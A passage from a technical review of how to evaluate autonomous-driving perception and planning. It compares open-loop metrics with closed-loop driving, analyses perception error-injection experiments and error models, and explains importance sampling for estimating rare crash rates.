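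This explains an odd result in the 2018 study. Adding up steering errors over successive images predicted driving no better than the plain absolute error did, even though the sum should reveal a steady drift to one side. Changing the recordings improved the predictions much more. When Codevilla and colleagues added recordings in which the expert's steering had been disturbed, the correlation for squared error rose from 0.39 to 0.54. With images from two side-facing cameras as well as the front one, it reached 0.77. Those recordings test recovery because they include views from a car that has gone off course.

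Other traffic adds errors that no recording contains. A lane change that cuts off another car looks safe in a replay because the other car keeps to its recorded path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also gives the example of slow driving, which has almost no effect over four seconds. Over a whole route, however, the car may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time.

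The problem also occurs in systems other than cars. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) examined planners that choose actions by predicting their consequences a few steps ahead. In one simulated task, a change made the planner's five-step predictions less accurate but increased its success rate.

### Scores that imitate driving

Newer scores are designed to capture some of what the replay loses. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes a benchmark that simulates the car following the path a network plans for the next few seconds, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The benchmark checks for collisions and for leaving the road, and rates progress, comfort and the time left before a possible collision. The composite score tracked closed-loop results better than distance from the human's path did.

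Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) added a test of recovery in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. They generated artificial camera views from positions up to two meters to either side of the human's path and let the planner continue from there. The score gives the most weight to views close to where the planner would have ended up. Across 83 planners, this two-stage score had a Pearson correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop results, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. The average distance from the human's path had almost no correlation with those results. Some of the planners merely hold a constant motion, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The planners also received the true positions of other vehicles, so this comparison provides little evidence about how realistic the artificial images are.

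In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) found weaker relationships on harder routes. They made 82 variants of one network by changing its inputs, image-processing layers and training time, and by randomly switching off 10–30% of its units while it drove. Each variant drove 36 simulated routes averaging 1.5 km. Their main measure of performance was the Driving Score, which multiplies the share of the route the car completes by a penalty for each collision or traffic violation.

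The count of relatively large steering errors correlated at 0.56 with the Driving Score, compared with 0.64 with completed trips in the 2018 study. For a related measure, based only on whether the network steers left, right or straight, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.22. Part of the drop may come from the switch from completed trips to the Driving Score, but Aich and colleagues found poor correlations with completed trips too.

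The paper's remedy is to give more weight to errors on images where the network is uncertain. The method runs the network several times on the same image, each time with different units switched off, and measures how much the answers vary. If *u* is that variance and *L* is the ordinary error on the image, the score averages *u*^γ × *L* over the recording, where γ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. Most of a recording is uneventful, so the weighting makes the few difficult moments count for more. It raised the best correlation from 0.61 to 0.69, which is the "over 13%" improvement in the paper's abstract.

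That gain is modest, and some of it may come from fitting the weights of the score's several error terms to the data, since the paper describes no separate set of models on which to check them. Two other results are more encouraging. The correlation rose to 0.80 when uncertainty was estimated from a group of separately trained networks. When one fixed network supplied the uncertainty for all 82 variants, the correlation was 0.67 or 0.73, depending on how long that network had trained. So the weighting seems to work mainly by finding difficult images, whichever network is under test.

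The team also drove small physical cars. In short staged encounters with traffic lights and moving toys, the uncertainty-weighted error correlated best with every driving measure. On longer outdoor routes, the ordinary error in steering and speed correlated slightly more strongly with the Driving Score.

### Eight planners on two benchmarks

Wang and colleagues asked whether NAVSIM's composite score predicts results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short simulated routes. They used only published results and found eight complete pairs of scores for planners tested on both benchmarks.

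| Planner | NAVSIM composite | NAVSIM collision sub-score | Driving Score | Routes without an infraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 45.8 | 16% |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 60.0 | 30% |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 61.7 | 31% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 73.9 | 50% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 76.2 | 50% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 42% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 89.2 | 70% |
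| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 83.0 | 60% |

The planners rank in nearly the same order on the composite and the Driving Score. SafeDrive ranks two places lower on the Driving Score than on the composite, and four others differ by one place. The squared rank differences add up to 8, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 48/504, or 0.90, with a *p*-value of 0.002.

A *p*-value that small is evidence that the two benchmarks are related, as expected, but it does not show how strongly. By a standard approximation, a ρ of 0.90 from eight pairs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. Leaving out UniAD lowers ρ to 0.86, and leaving out SafeDrive raises it to 0.96. Wang and colleagues propose a simpler formula, the product of the sub-scores for collisions, staying on the road and progress, which also gives 0.90. Adding the sub-scores for progress and staying on the road gives the same result.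 Eight planners are too few to choose among such formulas.

The correlations for the sub-scores are even less certain. Progress along the route correlated with the Driving Score at 0.83, and avoiding collisions at only 0.45. Wang and colleagues point to a ceiling effect in the collision scores. All eight planners score between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, which leaves little variation to correlate with the Driving Score, so the low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that collisions hardly matter. The plausible range for this correlation is about −0.4 to 0.9, and without SafeDrive it would be 0.67.

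SafeDrive has the best collision sub-score but only the fifth-best Driving Score. The paper attributes this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation needs checking, because the paper also says that the version of Bench2Drive used for these eight results reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. Because the Driving Score combines safety with progress, a weak correlation between it and the collision sub-score doesn't show that the sub-score predicts collisions poorly.

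For the older measure, distance from the human's path, the paper reports a ρ of −0.36 (*p* = 0.43) across seven planners, but the values in its table give about −0.14. With so few planners, both figures are consistent with no relationship and with a fairly strong one. The results from Cao and colleagues, which cover 83 planners, are much better evidence that this measure fails.

Rankings based on so few results can easily change. In those seven results, UniAD stays closer to the human's path than another planner, VAD, but has a slightly lower Driving Score. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a simulation built from real traffic, VAD had the lowest path error of five planners, but UniAD drove best. On Bench2Drive, which of the two has the higher Driving Score depends on whether the score counts slow driving. Repeated runs of one planner can differ by about 5 points, which is more than the gap between UniAD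 and VAD under either scoring rule.

The eight planners also differ in their sensors, training data and image-processing networks, and newer planners tend to do better on every test. The correlation may therefore reflect general progress in the field more than any link between the two tests. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, avoids this problem by varying only the size and training compute of one kind of model. As compute grew, both the open-loop error and the number of closed-loop failures fell along power-law curves. Within one family of models, tests on recorded data can therefore be a good guide to whether a larger model will drive better.

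### Detectors inside a driving system

A modular driving system separates detection from planning, so researchers can swap the detector without changing anything else. Schreier and colleagues did this with 16 models, using eight kinds of lidar detector, each taken halfway through training and at the end. Every model fed the same tracker and neural planner on the 36 routes that Aich's team later used.

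| Detector score | Correlation with Driving Score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Change in planned endpoint | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Average precision, the standard benchmark score, combines misses and false alarms over all cut-offs. The nuScenes Detection Score adds the accuracy of each object's position, size, heading and speed, and uses the distance between the detected and real objects' centers to assess each detection. The correlations between these scores and system performance are far higher than those for steering networks. Computing the scores takes about four minutes per detector, while the driving test takes three days.

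However, the study's design makes high correlations more likely, because Schreier and colleagues computed the detector scores on logs of the same drives that produced the Driving Scores. If a detector missed a car and the system hit it, that miss lowered both scores. Detector scores from an independent recording, made before anyone drove with the detector, would probably predict Driving Scores less well. The simulator also gave the system information about traffic lights and its own lane, and another planner might react to different errors.

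### Weighting errors by their consequences

The simplest way to make a detection score reflect consequences is to give nearby objects more weight. Schreier and colleagues found that this raised the correlation between average precision and collisions from 0.90 to 0.955. But the correlation with the Driving Score fell, because the weighted score is higher for cautious systems that finish less of the route. The right weighting therefore depends on which system failure the engineer wants to predict.

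Planner-centered metrics run the planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and measure the distance between the two planned paths. An error that doesn't change the plan doesn't affect the score. In the table above, both versions of this metric predicted collisions worse than any score based on average precision, so Schreier and colleagues advise against relying on such metrics alone. A likely reason for the poor predictions is that the distance between two planned paths has the same weakness as distance from a human's path. Planning to stop a meter too early gets the same score as planning to stop a meter too late, although only the late stop may cause a collision.

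The comparison covers only 16 detectors from eight designs, so the small differences in the Driving Score column could be due to chance. The gap for collisions is larger and harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from tests with only one planner.

The effort-based metrics of Kaul and colleagues do not require a planner. For each false alarm, they multiply the average braking that the phantom object would require by how long it lasts to get the speed lost. The phantom that lasted 19 seconds would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h. For each miss, they record the hardest braking that the undetected object would have required.

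Such weighting can reverse the ranking of two systems. On one public dataset, the tracking system CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than another tracker, AB3DMOT (about 40,200 against 36,200). But CenterPoint's phantoms were briefer and milder, and the total speed loss they caused was a third lower. On a second dataset, CenterPoint had more phantoms and a larger total speed loss.

Nobody has yet correlated Kaul and colleagues' metrics with closed-loop driving. One clear weakness is that the scores for misses ignore lanes, so they count any vehicle that could conceivably swerve into the car's path. Roughly 90% of the missed cars rated critical on the first dataset were not in the path, and their median sideways distance was over 20 m. Kaul and colleagues present the metrics as a way to find errors worth a closer look, which seems about right. They tested every detector at a single cut-off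 of 0.1, but suggest plotting total effort against recall as the cut-off varies. That plot would be more useful for choosing a cut-off than any of the correlations in this field.

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, put the consequences into the training itself. They assume a known controller and a model of how the system moves, and compute a risk for every combination of true state and perception error. The risk is the expected cost of what follows, or, for a more cautious designer, the average over only the worst outcomes. Training then minimizes

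ordinary error + λ × risk

where λ sets how much the risk counts.

The first example is a pendulum that a motor keeps upright using camera images. If the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side and the network estimates 0.4, the motor still pushes the right way. If the network estimates 0, the motor does nothing and the pendulum falls further. Both errors are 0.2, and ordinary training treats them alike. Adding the risk term to training raised the average time before failure from 234 steps to 492 in a 500-step test. In a separate experiment with only 50 training examples, choosing those examples from states where errors are most dangerous raised the average from 152 steps to the full 500. For a camera system that helps aircraft avoid each other, risk-driven design cut the simulated collision risk by up to 37%.

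This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the compared networks differed only in how they were trained and the safer training produced the safer system. But the method works only where engineers have a model of the system that they can use to compute the risks.

### Why a ranking gives no threshold

An acceptance threshold depends on how often the system fails, which a rank correlation doesn't measure. If all eight planners in the NAVSIM comparison had crashed ten times as often but ranked in the same order, ρ would still be 0.90. DriveSuprim had the best composite score, which made it a sensible choice from this group, but it failed to complete 40% of its routes cleanly.

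A line fitted through the points gives an estimated failure rate for each score, but the points scatter too widely around it to set a reliable threshold. SafeDrive and SparseDriveV2 have composite scores of 91.6 and 92.0, yet one failed on 58% of the routes and the other on 30%. Any pass mark below 91.6 would accept both. A threshold has to hold for the particular system being deployed, and an average over other systems doesn't ensure that.

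The relationship between model scores and system performance may not hold at the failure rates required on public roads. The planners tested failed on 30% to 84% of their routes, while a car on public roads has to fail thousands of times less often, and there are no data points at such low rates. A pass mark for one test can also be wrong for another. The two-stage score of Cao and colleagues has a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop results but is typically lower, so the two tests would need different pass marks.

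Finally, each point on such a graph is a different system, so the graph can't show how much safer a given car would become if its own detector missed half as many pedestrians. Moving from one planner to the next changes the network, the sensors and the training data together. Even the 16 detectors, which shared one planner, differed in which objects they missed and for how long, as well as in how many. To measure that effect, engineers have to keep the rest of the car fixed and change only the detector's errors.

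## Injecting errors and counting the failures

In error injection, engineers corrupt the component's output on purpose while the complete system runs, usually in simulation, and count how often the system fails. Because they set the error rate, they can repeat the test at several rates and plot the response curve.

### Designing the experiment

A driving system turns sensor signals into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and the planner acts on that list. Engineers can inject errors into the signals, the list or any stage in between. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes a simulator that injects errors into the detection modules inside a perception system, at chosen times and with chosen probabilities, to trace how they spread to the module that locates objects. This is useful for improving the perception software. Injecting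 errors into the finished object list is better for setting an acceptance threshold, because the threshold limits the errors in that list. It also means the simulator doesn't have to produce realistic camera images.

The engineers then decide which errors to inject. They can delete a real object, add a phantom, shift an object's position or delay the whole list. For each type they vary how often the error occurs, how long it lasts and which object it affects.

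The tests need a baseline of runs without injected errors. These runs should use the same traffic, software and settings as the runs with errors, because testers will attribute any difference in the results to the errors. The tests should be closed-loop, so that the car can make up for an error by replanning.

For each run, the engineers record whether the system failed and usually a safety margin, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle. Most runs end without a collision, but every run has a smallest distance, so engineers can detect a change in the margin after far fewer runs than a change in the collision rate.

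Logistic regression is the usual way to compare failure rates. It works with odds, the probability of failure *F* divided by the probability of no failure, and fits

ln(*F* / (1 − *F*)) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

where *x*₁ is 1 for runs at the lowest injected error rate and 0 for all others, *x*₂ does the same for the next rate, and so on. The baseline odds are e^β₀. The odds ratio e^β₁ is the factor by which the lowest error rate multiplies them. If 1% of baseline runs fail, an odds ratio of 2 means that about 2% fail. Each error rate has its own coefficient, so the fit assumes nothing about the shape of the response curve.

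### 18,356 simulated crossings

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) simulates a car that has to cross a one-way street without traffic lights. Five other vehicles approach on that street at up to 54 km/h and have the right of way. The car's controller predicts the gaps between them, picks the nearest one the car can reach within the speed limit, and adjusts the car's speed to arrive in the middle of that gap. A run ends when the car gets across, collides, or stops for good because it finds no gap.

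The team injected six types of error into the object list. Varying the settings for each type, such as the size of a blind region or the vehicle affected, gave 20 variants. They tested every variant at five probabilities from 1% to 50%, in an intermittent and a permanent form. The software randomly decides whether an intermittent error is present in each control cycle, about every 14.5 milliseconds, but decides only once, at the start, whether a permanent error is present for the whole run. Each of the 200 combinations had about 50 runs. In total, there were 9,661 valid runs with injection and 8,695 baseline runs.

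| Error probability | Odds ratio for a collision | 95% confidence interval | Approximate collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | – | 1.3% |
| 1% | 0.64 | 0.36–1.05 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.64–1.53 | 1.3% |
| 10% | 2.36 | 1.70–3.24 | 3.0% |
| 25% | 3.47 | 2.59–4.61 | 4.3% |
| 50% | 8.53 | 6.73–10.86 | 10.0% |

The collision rates in the last column follow from the published odds ratios and standard errors, which imply about 112 collisions in the baseline runs, 16 in the 1% runs and 25 in the 5% runs.

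The type of error, its duration and its target also mattered:

| Injected error | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 | 3.91–6.88 |
| Blind region | 4.92 | 3.69–6.54 |
| Positions rotated around the car | 2.52 | 1.94–3.27 |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 | 1.53–3.17 |
| Delay | 1.81 | 1.11–2.81 |
| Wrong distances | 1.46 | 0.68–2.74 |
| All types, permanent | 3.86 | 3.08–4.87 |
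| All types, intermittent | 2.34 | 1.83–3.01 |
| Miss or phantom, first crossing car | 6.09 | 4.47–8.25 |
| Miss or phantom, second crossing car | 5.00 | 3.60–6.87 |
| Miss or phantom, third crossing car | 0.24 | 0.06–0.63 |

The ranking of error types depends on the severity the researchers chose for each one, such as the angle of a rotation or the length of a delay. Rotating all positions 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, more than the average missed vehicle did, while rotations to the left had no measurable effect at any angle. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but a delay of 0.29 seconds did not measurably change them.

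The effect of the target probably depends on this particular traffic. Nascimento and colleagues expect that other starting positions or speeds would change which vehicle matters most. At this intersection, though, the difference between targets is large, and an overall miss rate would hide it.

The odds ratios are based only on collisions. A phantom vehicle can also make the car wait forever at the intersection, and that run is recorded as collision-free. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report unsuccessful crossings too. Collision results alone can't support a limit on false alarms, because a car that never moves would look perfectly safe.

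### Does the flat stretch justify a 5% threshold?

The evidence is too weak to show that the car tolerates an error probability of 5%, even though the response curve looks flat up to that point. With only about 25 collisions at 5%, the confidence interval for the odds ratio extends to 1.53, so errors at this rate could raise the odds of a collision by about half. To show that 5% is an acceptable limit, an engineer would have to set the largest tolerable increase beforehand and keep testing until the whole interval lay below it.

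The collision rate along the flat stretch is also high enough to hide small increases. The baseline car, which already had simulated sensor noise, collided in about one crossing out of 78. One extra collision per 1,000 crossings would be too small to notice at that rate, though it would double the rate of a car that normally collides once in 1,000 crossings.

The 5% figure also averages over all 20 variants, some of which seem to be harmless at any error rate. A detector that misses the first crossing car 5% of the time could be much more dangerous than the average suggests. Each variant had only about 100 runs at this rate, and even 100 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of 3%.

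Permanent and intermittent errors give "5%" different meanings. With permanent errors, 5% of runs contain an error from start to finish and the rest contain none. If *F*₀ is the collision rate without an error and *F*₁ the rate with one, the response curve at error probability *e* has to be a straight line:

*F*(*e*) = (1 − *e*) *F*₀ + *e* *F*₁

Such a line has no flat stretch if the error does any harm. The results for permanent errors imply that *F*₁ is around 20%, if the runs without an error were like the baseline. At *e* = 0.05 the collision rate would then be about 2.3%, well above the baseline's 1.3%. An engineer who saw no increase at *e* = 0.05 would have too few runs to detect it.

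An intermittent error rate of 5% means that the error is present in one control cycle out of 20, usually for a single cycle at a time. A vehicle that vanishes for 14.5 milliseconds hardly disturbs a controller planning several seconds ahead. A real detector with the same miss rate might lose the vehicle for a full second, so a flat curve measured with intermittent errors wouldn't apply to it.

Even a well-measured flat stretch would apply to only one intersection, one traffic pattern and one simplified controller. Nascimento and colleagues say the size of the effects depends on the scenario and implementation they tested.

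### A baseline that doesn't match

The distances raise a more basic doubt about the comparison. The smallest distance to a crossing vehicle averaged 8.62 m in the baseline and 7.02 m with injection switched on. This loss hardly depended on the error rate:

| Error probability | Loss of minimum distance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.62 m |
| 5% | 1.57 m |
| 10% | 1.55 m |
| 25% | 1.52 m |
| 50% | 1.77 m |

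Nascimento and colleagues interpret the lost distance as a reduced safety margin that would not show up in a count of collisions. Strangely, though, errors with a probability of 1% reduced the distance almost as much as errors with a probability of 50%. Half of the runs at 1% were of the permanent kind, and about 99 out of 100 of those contained no injected error.

Permanent errors can't account for the whole loss reported for them. A permanent error was present in 18.2% of runs, averaged over the five probabilities. If every one of those runs had ended with a distance of zero and the others had matched the baseline, the average loss would have been 0.182 × 8.62 m, or 1.57 m. The reported loss is 1.73 m, with a confidence interval of 1.68 to 1.77 m. So the runs with injection switched on must have differed from the baseline in some other way.

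The description of the experiment lists no other difference. One possible cause is the injection software, which might have changed the timing of the control loop even when it left the object list unchanged. Whatever the cause, it could also have affected the number of collisions.

The result for the third crossing car is weak evidence of this. About 41% of those runs contained no injected error. Even if the errors had prevented every collision in the remaining runs, the odds ratio should have been about 0.41, but the reported figure is 0.24. Chance could explain the gap, since the confidence interval reaches 0.63, but so could a lower collision rate in the injection runs to begin with.

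In that case the flat stretch could be an artifact. Comparing the injection runs with each other avoids the doubtful baseline. The odds of a collision were about 1.6 times as high at 5% as at 1%, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.9, which is compatible with both no increase and almost a tripling. The rise at higher rates still appears in this comparison, with the odds at 50% about 13 times those at 1%.

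The experiment probably already contains a better baseline. In nearly 4,000 of the permanent-error runs, the injection software was on, but the random draw at the start resulted in no error being injected. Those runs differ from the others only in the error. Nascimento and colleagues ask future studies to report how often errors were actually active, which would make this comparison possible.

### How long an error lasts

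Intermittent errors at the intersection almost never lasted long enough to resemble the tracking losses that cause crashes in other tests. A gap of 0.4 seconds requires errors in 28 consecutive control cycles. Even at an error probability of 50%, the chance that a given stretch of 28 cycles is all errors is about 1 in 270 million.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, the December 2025 study of simulated highway driving, reports that gaps of more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of runs, compared with none in the baseline. It gives no collision rates for shorter or longer gaps, so 0.4 seconds may not be the duration at which collisions begin. Finding that duration would require varying the gap length in small steps, as Nascimento and colleagues varied the probability.

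Phantom vehicles caused problems even sooner, triggering emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. In nearly three quarters of those cases, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Requiring three consecutive detections before emergency braking cut false alarms by 63.7%. Separately, slowing the car when detections became unstable reduced collisions after missed detections from 27.3% to 9.4%, but made trips 6.8% longer.

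In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues varied the frequency and duration of misses separately. They replaced the perception software with a perception error model, a statistical stand-in that takes the true list of objects from the simulator and returns the list a perception component might report. The model processes no sensor data, so it needs much less computation than running a detector on simulated images.

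Their model for misses is a Markov chain with two states, detected and missed. If *q* is the probability that a detected object is missed in the next image, and *r* the probability that a missed object reappears, then

miss rate = *q* / (*q* + *r*)

average gap = 1 / *r* images

An engineer can therefore hold the miss rate fixed and change the length of the gaps. At ten images a second, *q* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.9 give a miss rate of 10% with gaps of about a tenth of a second. With *q* = 0.011 and *r* = 0.1, the miss rate is still 10%, but the gaps last one second on average.

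The team connected this model to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and had the simulated car catch up with another vehicle and follow it to a red light. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate until that rate reached about 75%, then stayed flat. The length of the longest gap without a detection had a much stronger effect. The car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate as long as every gap was short.

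A threshold based on this flat stretch would allow a miss rate of 25%, five times the limit suggested by the intersection. The researchers ran each setting at least 30 times, but 30 runs without a collision can't rule out a collision rate of nearly 10%, so neither number is safe to use.

In another scenario, the dangerous tracking losses were short and frequent. A pedestrian walked across the car's path, and the perception error model detected the pedestrian in every image but sometimes treated them as a new object. When that happened about half the time, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, did not predict that their paths would cross, and did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this to a fatal accident in March 2018, in which an experimental self-driving car hit a pedestrian crossing the road. Brief losses matter less for a vehicle directly ahead, because it is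 in the way whatever its speed.

In another test, a pedestrian stood in the middle of the road. Apollo failed to handle this safely even with perfect perception, and adding position errors made no clear difference. The response curve in such a case is flat and high. No limit on detector error would make the car safe, because the fault is in the planner.

### Testing camera and lidar through their errors

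These tests used errors set by hand. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, instead learned the errors from recordings. They ran Apollo's perception software on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 20-second driving scenes, and compared its output with the labeled objects. They did this with the front camera alone, with lidar (a laser scanner) alone, and with camera, lidar and radar combined.

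They divided the area around the car into rings 10 m deep and sectors of 30°, and distinguished four levels of visibility for partly hidden objects. Each combination of ring, sector and visibility level has its own two-state Markov chain for misses and its own normal distribution for errors in distance and direction. Some combinations had little data, so the fitting procedure pulled their values toward those of neighboring areas. The resulting model misses distant or hidden objects more often than near ones in plain view, as the real software does.

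The team tested each setup 500 times in three scenarios and counted any approach closer than 1 m as equivalent to a collision.

| Scenario | Camera | Lidar | Full setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps in front of the car | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both together | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera detected the pedestrian about as often as the other setups did. It failed because it located the pedestrian in the wrong place, so the planner did not predict the collision. The camera and the lidar would both have met an acceptance threshold for the miss rate alone. In the 2020 tests, position errors had made little difference to safety, presumably because the errors set by hand were smaller than the camera's real ones.

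The combined scenario was the safest for the camera, even though it had two obstacles, because the car drove more slowly around them. Where lidar had no failures in 500 runs, its true failure rate could still be 0.6%, and estimating lower rates requires special sampling methods.

### Do injected errors resemble real ones?

The main objection to error injection is that a car may react differently to artificial errors than to the errors its own detector makes. In the intersection test, the software injected errors at random, regardless of what was happening on the road. Real misses cluster, and their causes, such as glare or another vehicle in the way, may also make the situation more dangerous. A response curve based on independent, random errors can therefore overestimate or underestimate how often real errors lead to failures.

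Errors can instead be learned from recordings, but how well this works depends on what the error model captures. The 2023 model computes errors only for objects that exist, so it never produces a phantom object. It also treats each object separately, although a patch of glare can hide several at once. The only history its Markov chain uses is whether the object was detected one step earlier. The labels in nuScenes are half a second apart, so a model fitted to them can hardly resolve the 0.4-second detection gaps that caused collisions on the simulated highway.

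*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) addresses some of these gaps with a neural network that takes the whole scene as input. The network can generate phantoms, duplicate detections, and errors that affect groups of objects together, such as a row of parked cars all detected as facing the wrong way. When trained to imitate three camera-based detectors, it reproduced their precision 15% to 32% more closely than the best simpler error models did.

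They then checked whether a planner behaves the same with the imitation as with the real detector, which is a better test than comparing error statistics. The table gives the share of scenes in which the path planned for the next three seconds hits another object.

| Detector | With real detector | With error model | With worst plausible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 5.88% |
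| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 6.28% |

The first two columns are close. The imitation overstated the collision rate by a similar amount each time, so it would still be useful for comparing detectors. But this was an open-loop test, and small differences between real and imitated errors could grow in closed-loop driving.

For the last column, Hanselmann and colleagues searched the error model for the plausible errors most likely to cause a collision. These errors were no larger than those the real detector typically makes, but they raised the rate of planned collisions by up to 85%. So matching the average size of a detector's errors isn't enough to predict how a planner will respond. Because the search looks only for bad cases, it can reveal weaknesses in the planner but not how often they would matter on the road.

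In the 2023 study, Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid only if the car behaves much the same with it as with the real perception system. When the model is built from real recordings, checking this properly requires physical tests. They consider comparing the size and distribution of the errors easier but less convincing. By their standard, neither their own model nor the one from Hanselmann and colleagues has been fully validated for closed-loop driving.

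Even a perfect imitation of today's detector would give only one point on the response curve, the failure rate at today's error rate. To get the other points, engineers have to change the error rate artificially. They could start from a learned model and lower *q* while leaving *r* alone, which makes misses rarer but keeps the gaps the same length. This seems better than inventing errors from scratch, but it assumes that an improved detector would make fewer errors of the same kind. If retraining mostly removes the short, easy misses and leaves the long ones, the miss rate will fall much faster than the number of collisions.

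## Estimating failures too rare to observe directly

Error injection works well when the system fails often enough to count, but failures on public roads need to be far too rare to show up in a few hundred runs. Engineers can make failures artificially common in simulation and then correct the estimated failure rate to account for this. The correction is mathematically sound, but the estimate can still be wrong by many orders of magnitude while looking precise.

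### How many runs it takes

If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing no failure in *N* runs is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*. After *N* runs without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below 3/*N*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing with the same confidence that *p* is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, or about 4.7 million runs if one of them fails.

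Estimating *p* takes many more runs than bounding it. The relative standard error of the observed failure rate is about 1/√(*Np*), where *Np* is the expected number of failures. A test with 100 failures gives an error of about 10%, and one with 10,000 failures gives about 1%. For a failure that happens once in a million runs, getting the error down to 1% takes about 10 billion runs.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,000 simulations of a commercial self-driving truck, which took 26 hours and produced no collisions. At that rate, one machine would need about 15,000 years to complete 10 billion runs. An estimate with 10% precision would still take 150 years.

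### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling replaces the real conditions with harsher ones and gives each run a weight. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of run *x* under real conditions and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. The estimate is

*F* ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*), summed over the runs that failed

A failed run that the test made a thousand times more likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. The test distribution *q* is called the proposal.

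In the earlier example of a pedestrian missed independently in all five images, the failure probability was 0.00001, so 1,000 ordinary runs will almost certainly include no failures. Raising the miss probability per image from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the car fail in one run out of 32, or about 31 times in 1,000 runs. Each failure gets a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁵ = 0.00032, so the estimated failure probability is 31 × 0.00032 / 1,000, or 0.0000099. Its standard error is about 18%. Ordinary sampling would need over three million runs to be as precise.

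The same 31 failures also give the failure probability at other miss rates, because only the weights change:

| Miss rate per image | Weight of each failure | Estimate from 31 failures | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00001 | 0.00000031 | 0.00000031 |
| 10% | 0.00032 | 0.0000099 | 0.00001 |
| 20% | 0.01024 | 0.00032 | 0.00032 |

One set of runs can thus trace a whole response curve, including the part where failures are too rare to see.

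This example is easy because the car can fail in only one way, so every failure has the same weight. Real systems fail in many ways. If the proposal makes some kinds of failure common and leaves others rare, a few runs with very large weights can dominate the estimate, or the test may never produce the rare failures.

### Tightening the criterion in stages

The ideal proposal distribution would generate only failures, in their real proportions. Writing it down requires already knowing the failure probability we want to estimate, so the cross-entropy method works toward this distribution in stages.

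Engineers first run a batch under ordinary conditions and rank the runs by a safety score, such as the smallest gap to another vehicle. Perhaps no car crashed, but the gap fell below 8 m in the worst few percent of runs. They temporarily treat those runs as failures and adjust the proposal to make similar runs more likely. In the next batch, the gap may fall below 5 m in the worst few percent. They repeat this until the worst few percent are actual crashes, then freeze the proposal, run a fresh batch and apply the weights.

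### Zero crashes in 10,000 runs

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, combined this procedure with a perception error model, a statistical stand-in for the detector. They trained YOLO, a widely used detector, on street images from the public KITTI dataset. They then trained a small neural network to predict whether YOLO would find a vehicle, based on 14 numbers that encode the vehicle's type, position and rotation, and how much of it is hidden. The training data contained 37,498 labeled vehicles and other obstacles.

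The error model's ROC-AUC was 0.777. This means that, given a randomly chosen obstacle that YOLO found and another that it missed, the model gives the found one the higher detection probability 77.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the CARLA driving simulator, a car follows another at 70 km/h, starting 15 m behind. The front car stops abruptly. The rear car applies its emergency brakes if it detects an obstacle within 10 m, and a gap of less than 2 m counts as a crash. Each run has 100 steps of 0.05 seconds. At every step, the software draws a new random answer from the error model, which is the only source of randomness in the simulation.

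The adaptive method used ten stages of 100 runs and a final batch of 100. Innes and Ramamoorthy compared it with ordinary sampling and with a naive proposal that detects the vehicle half the time, whatever the situation. They repeated each test ten times.

| Sampling method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 of 10,000 | 0 | – |
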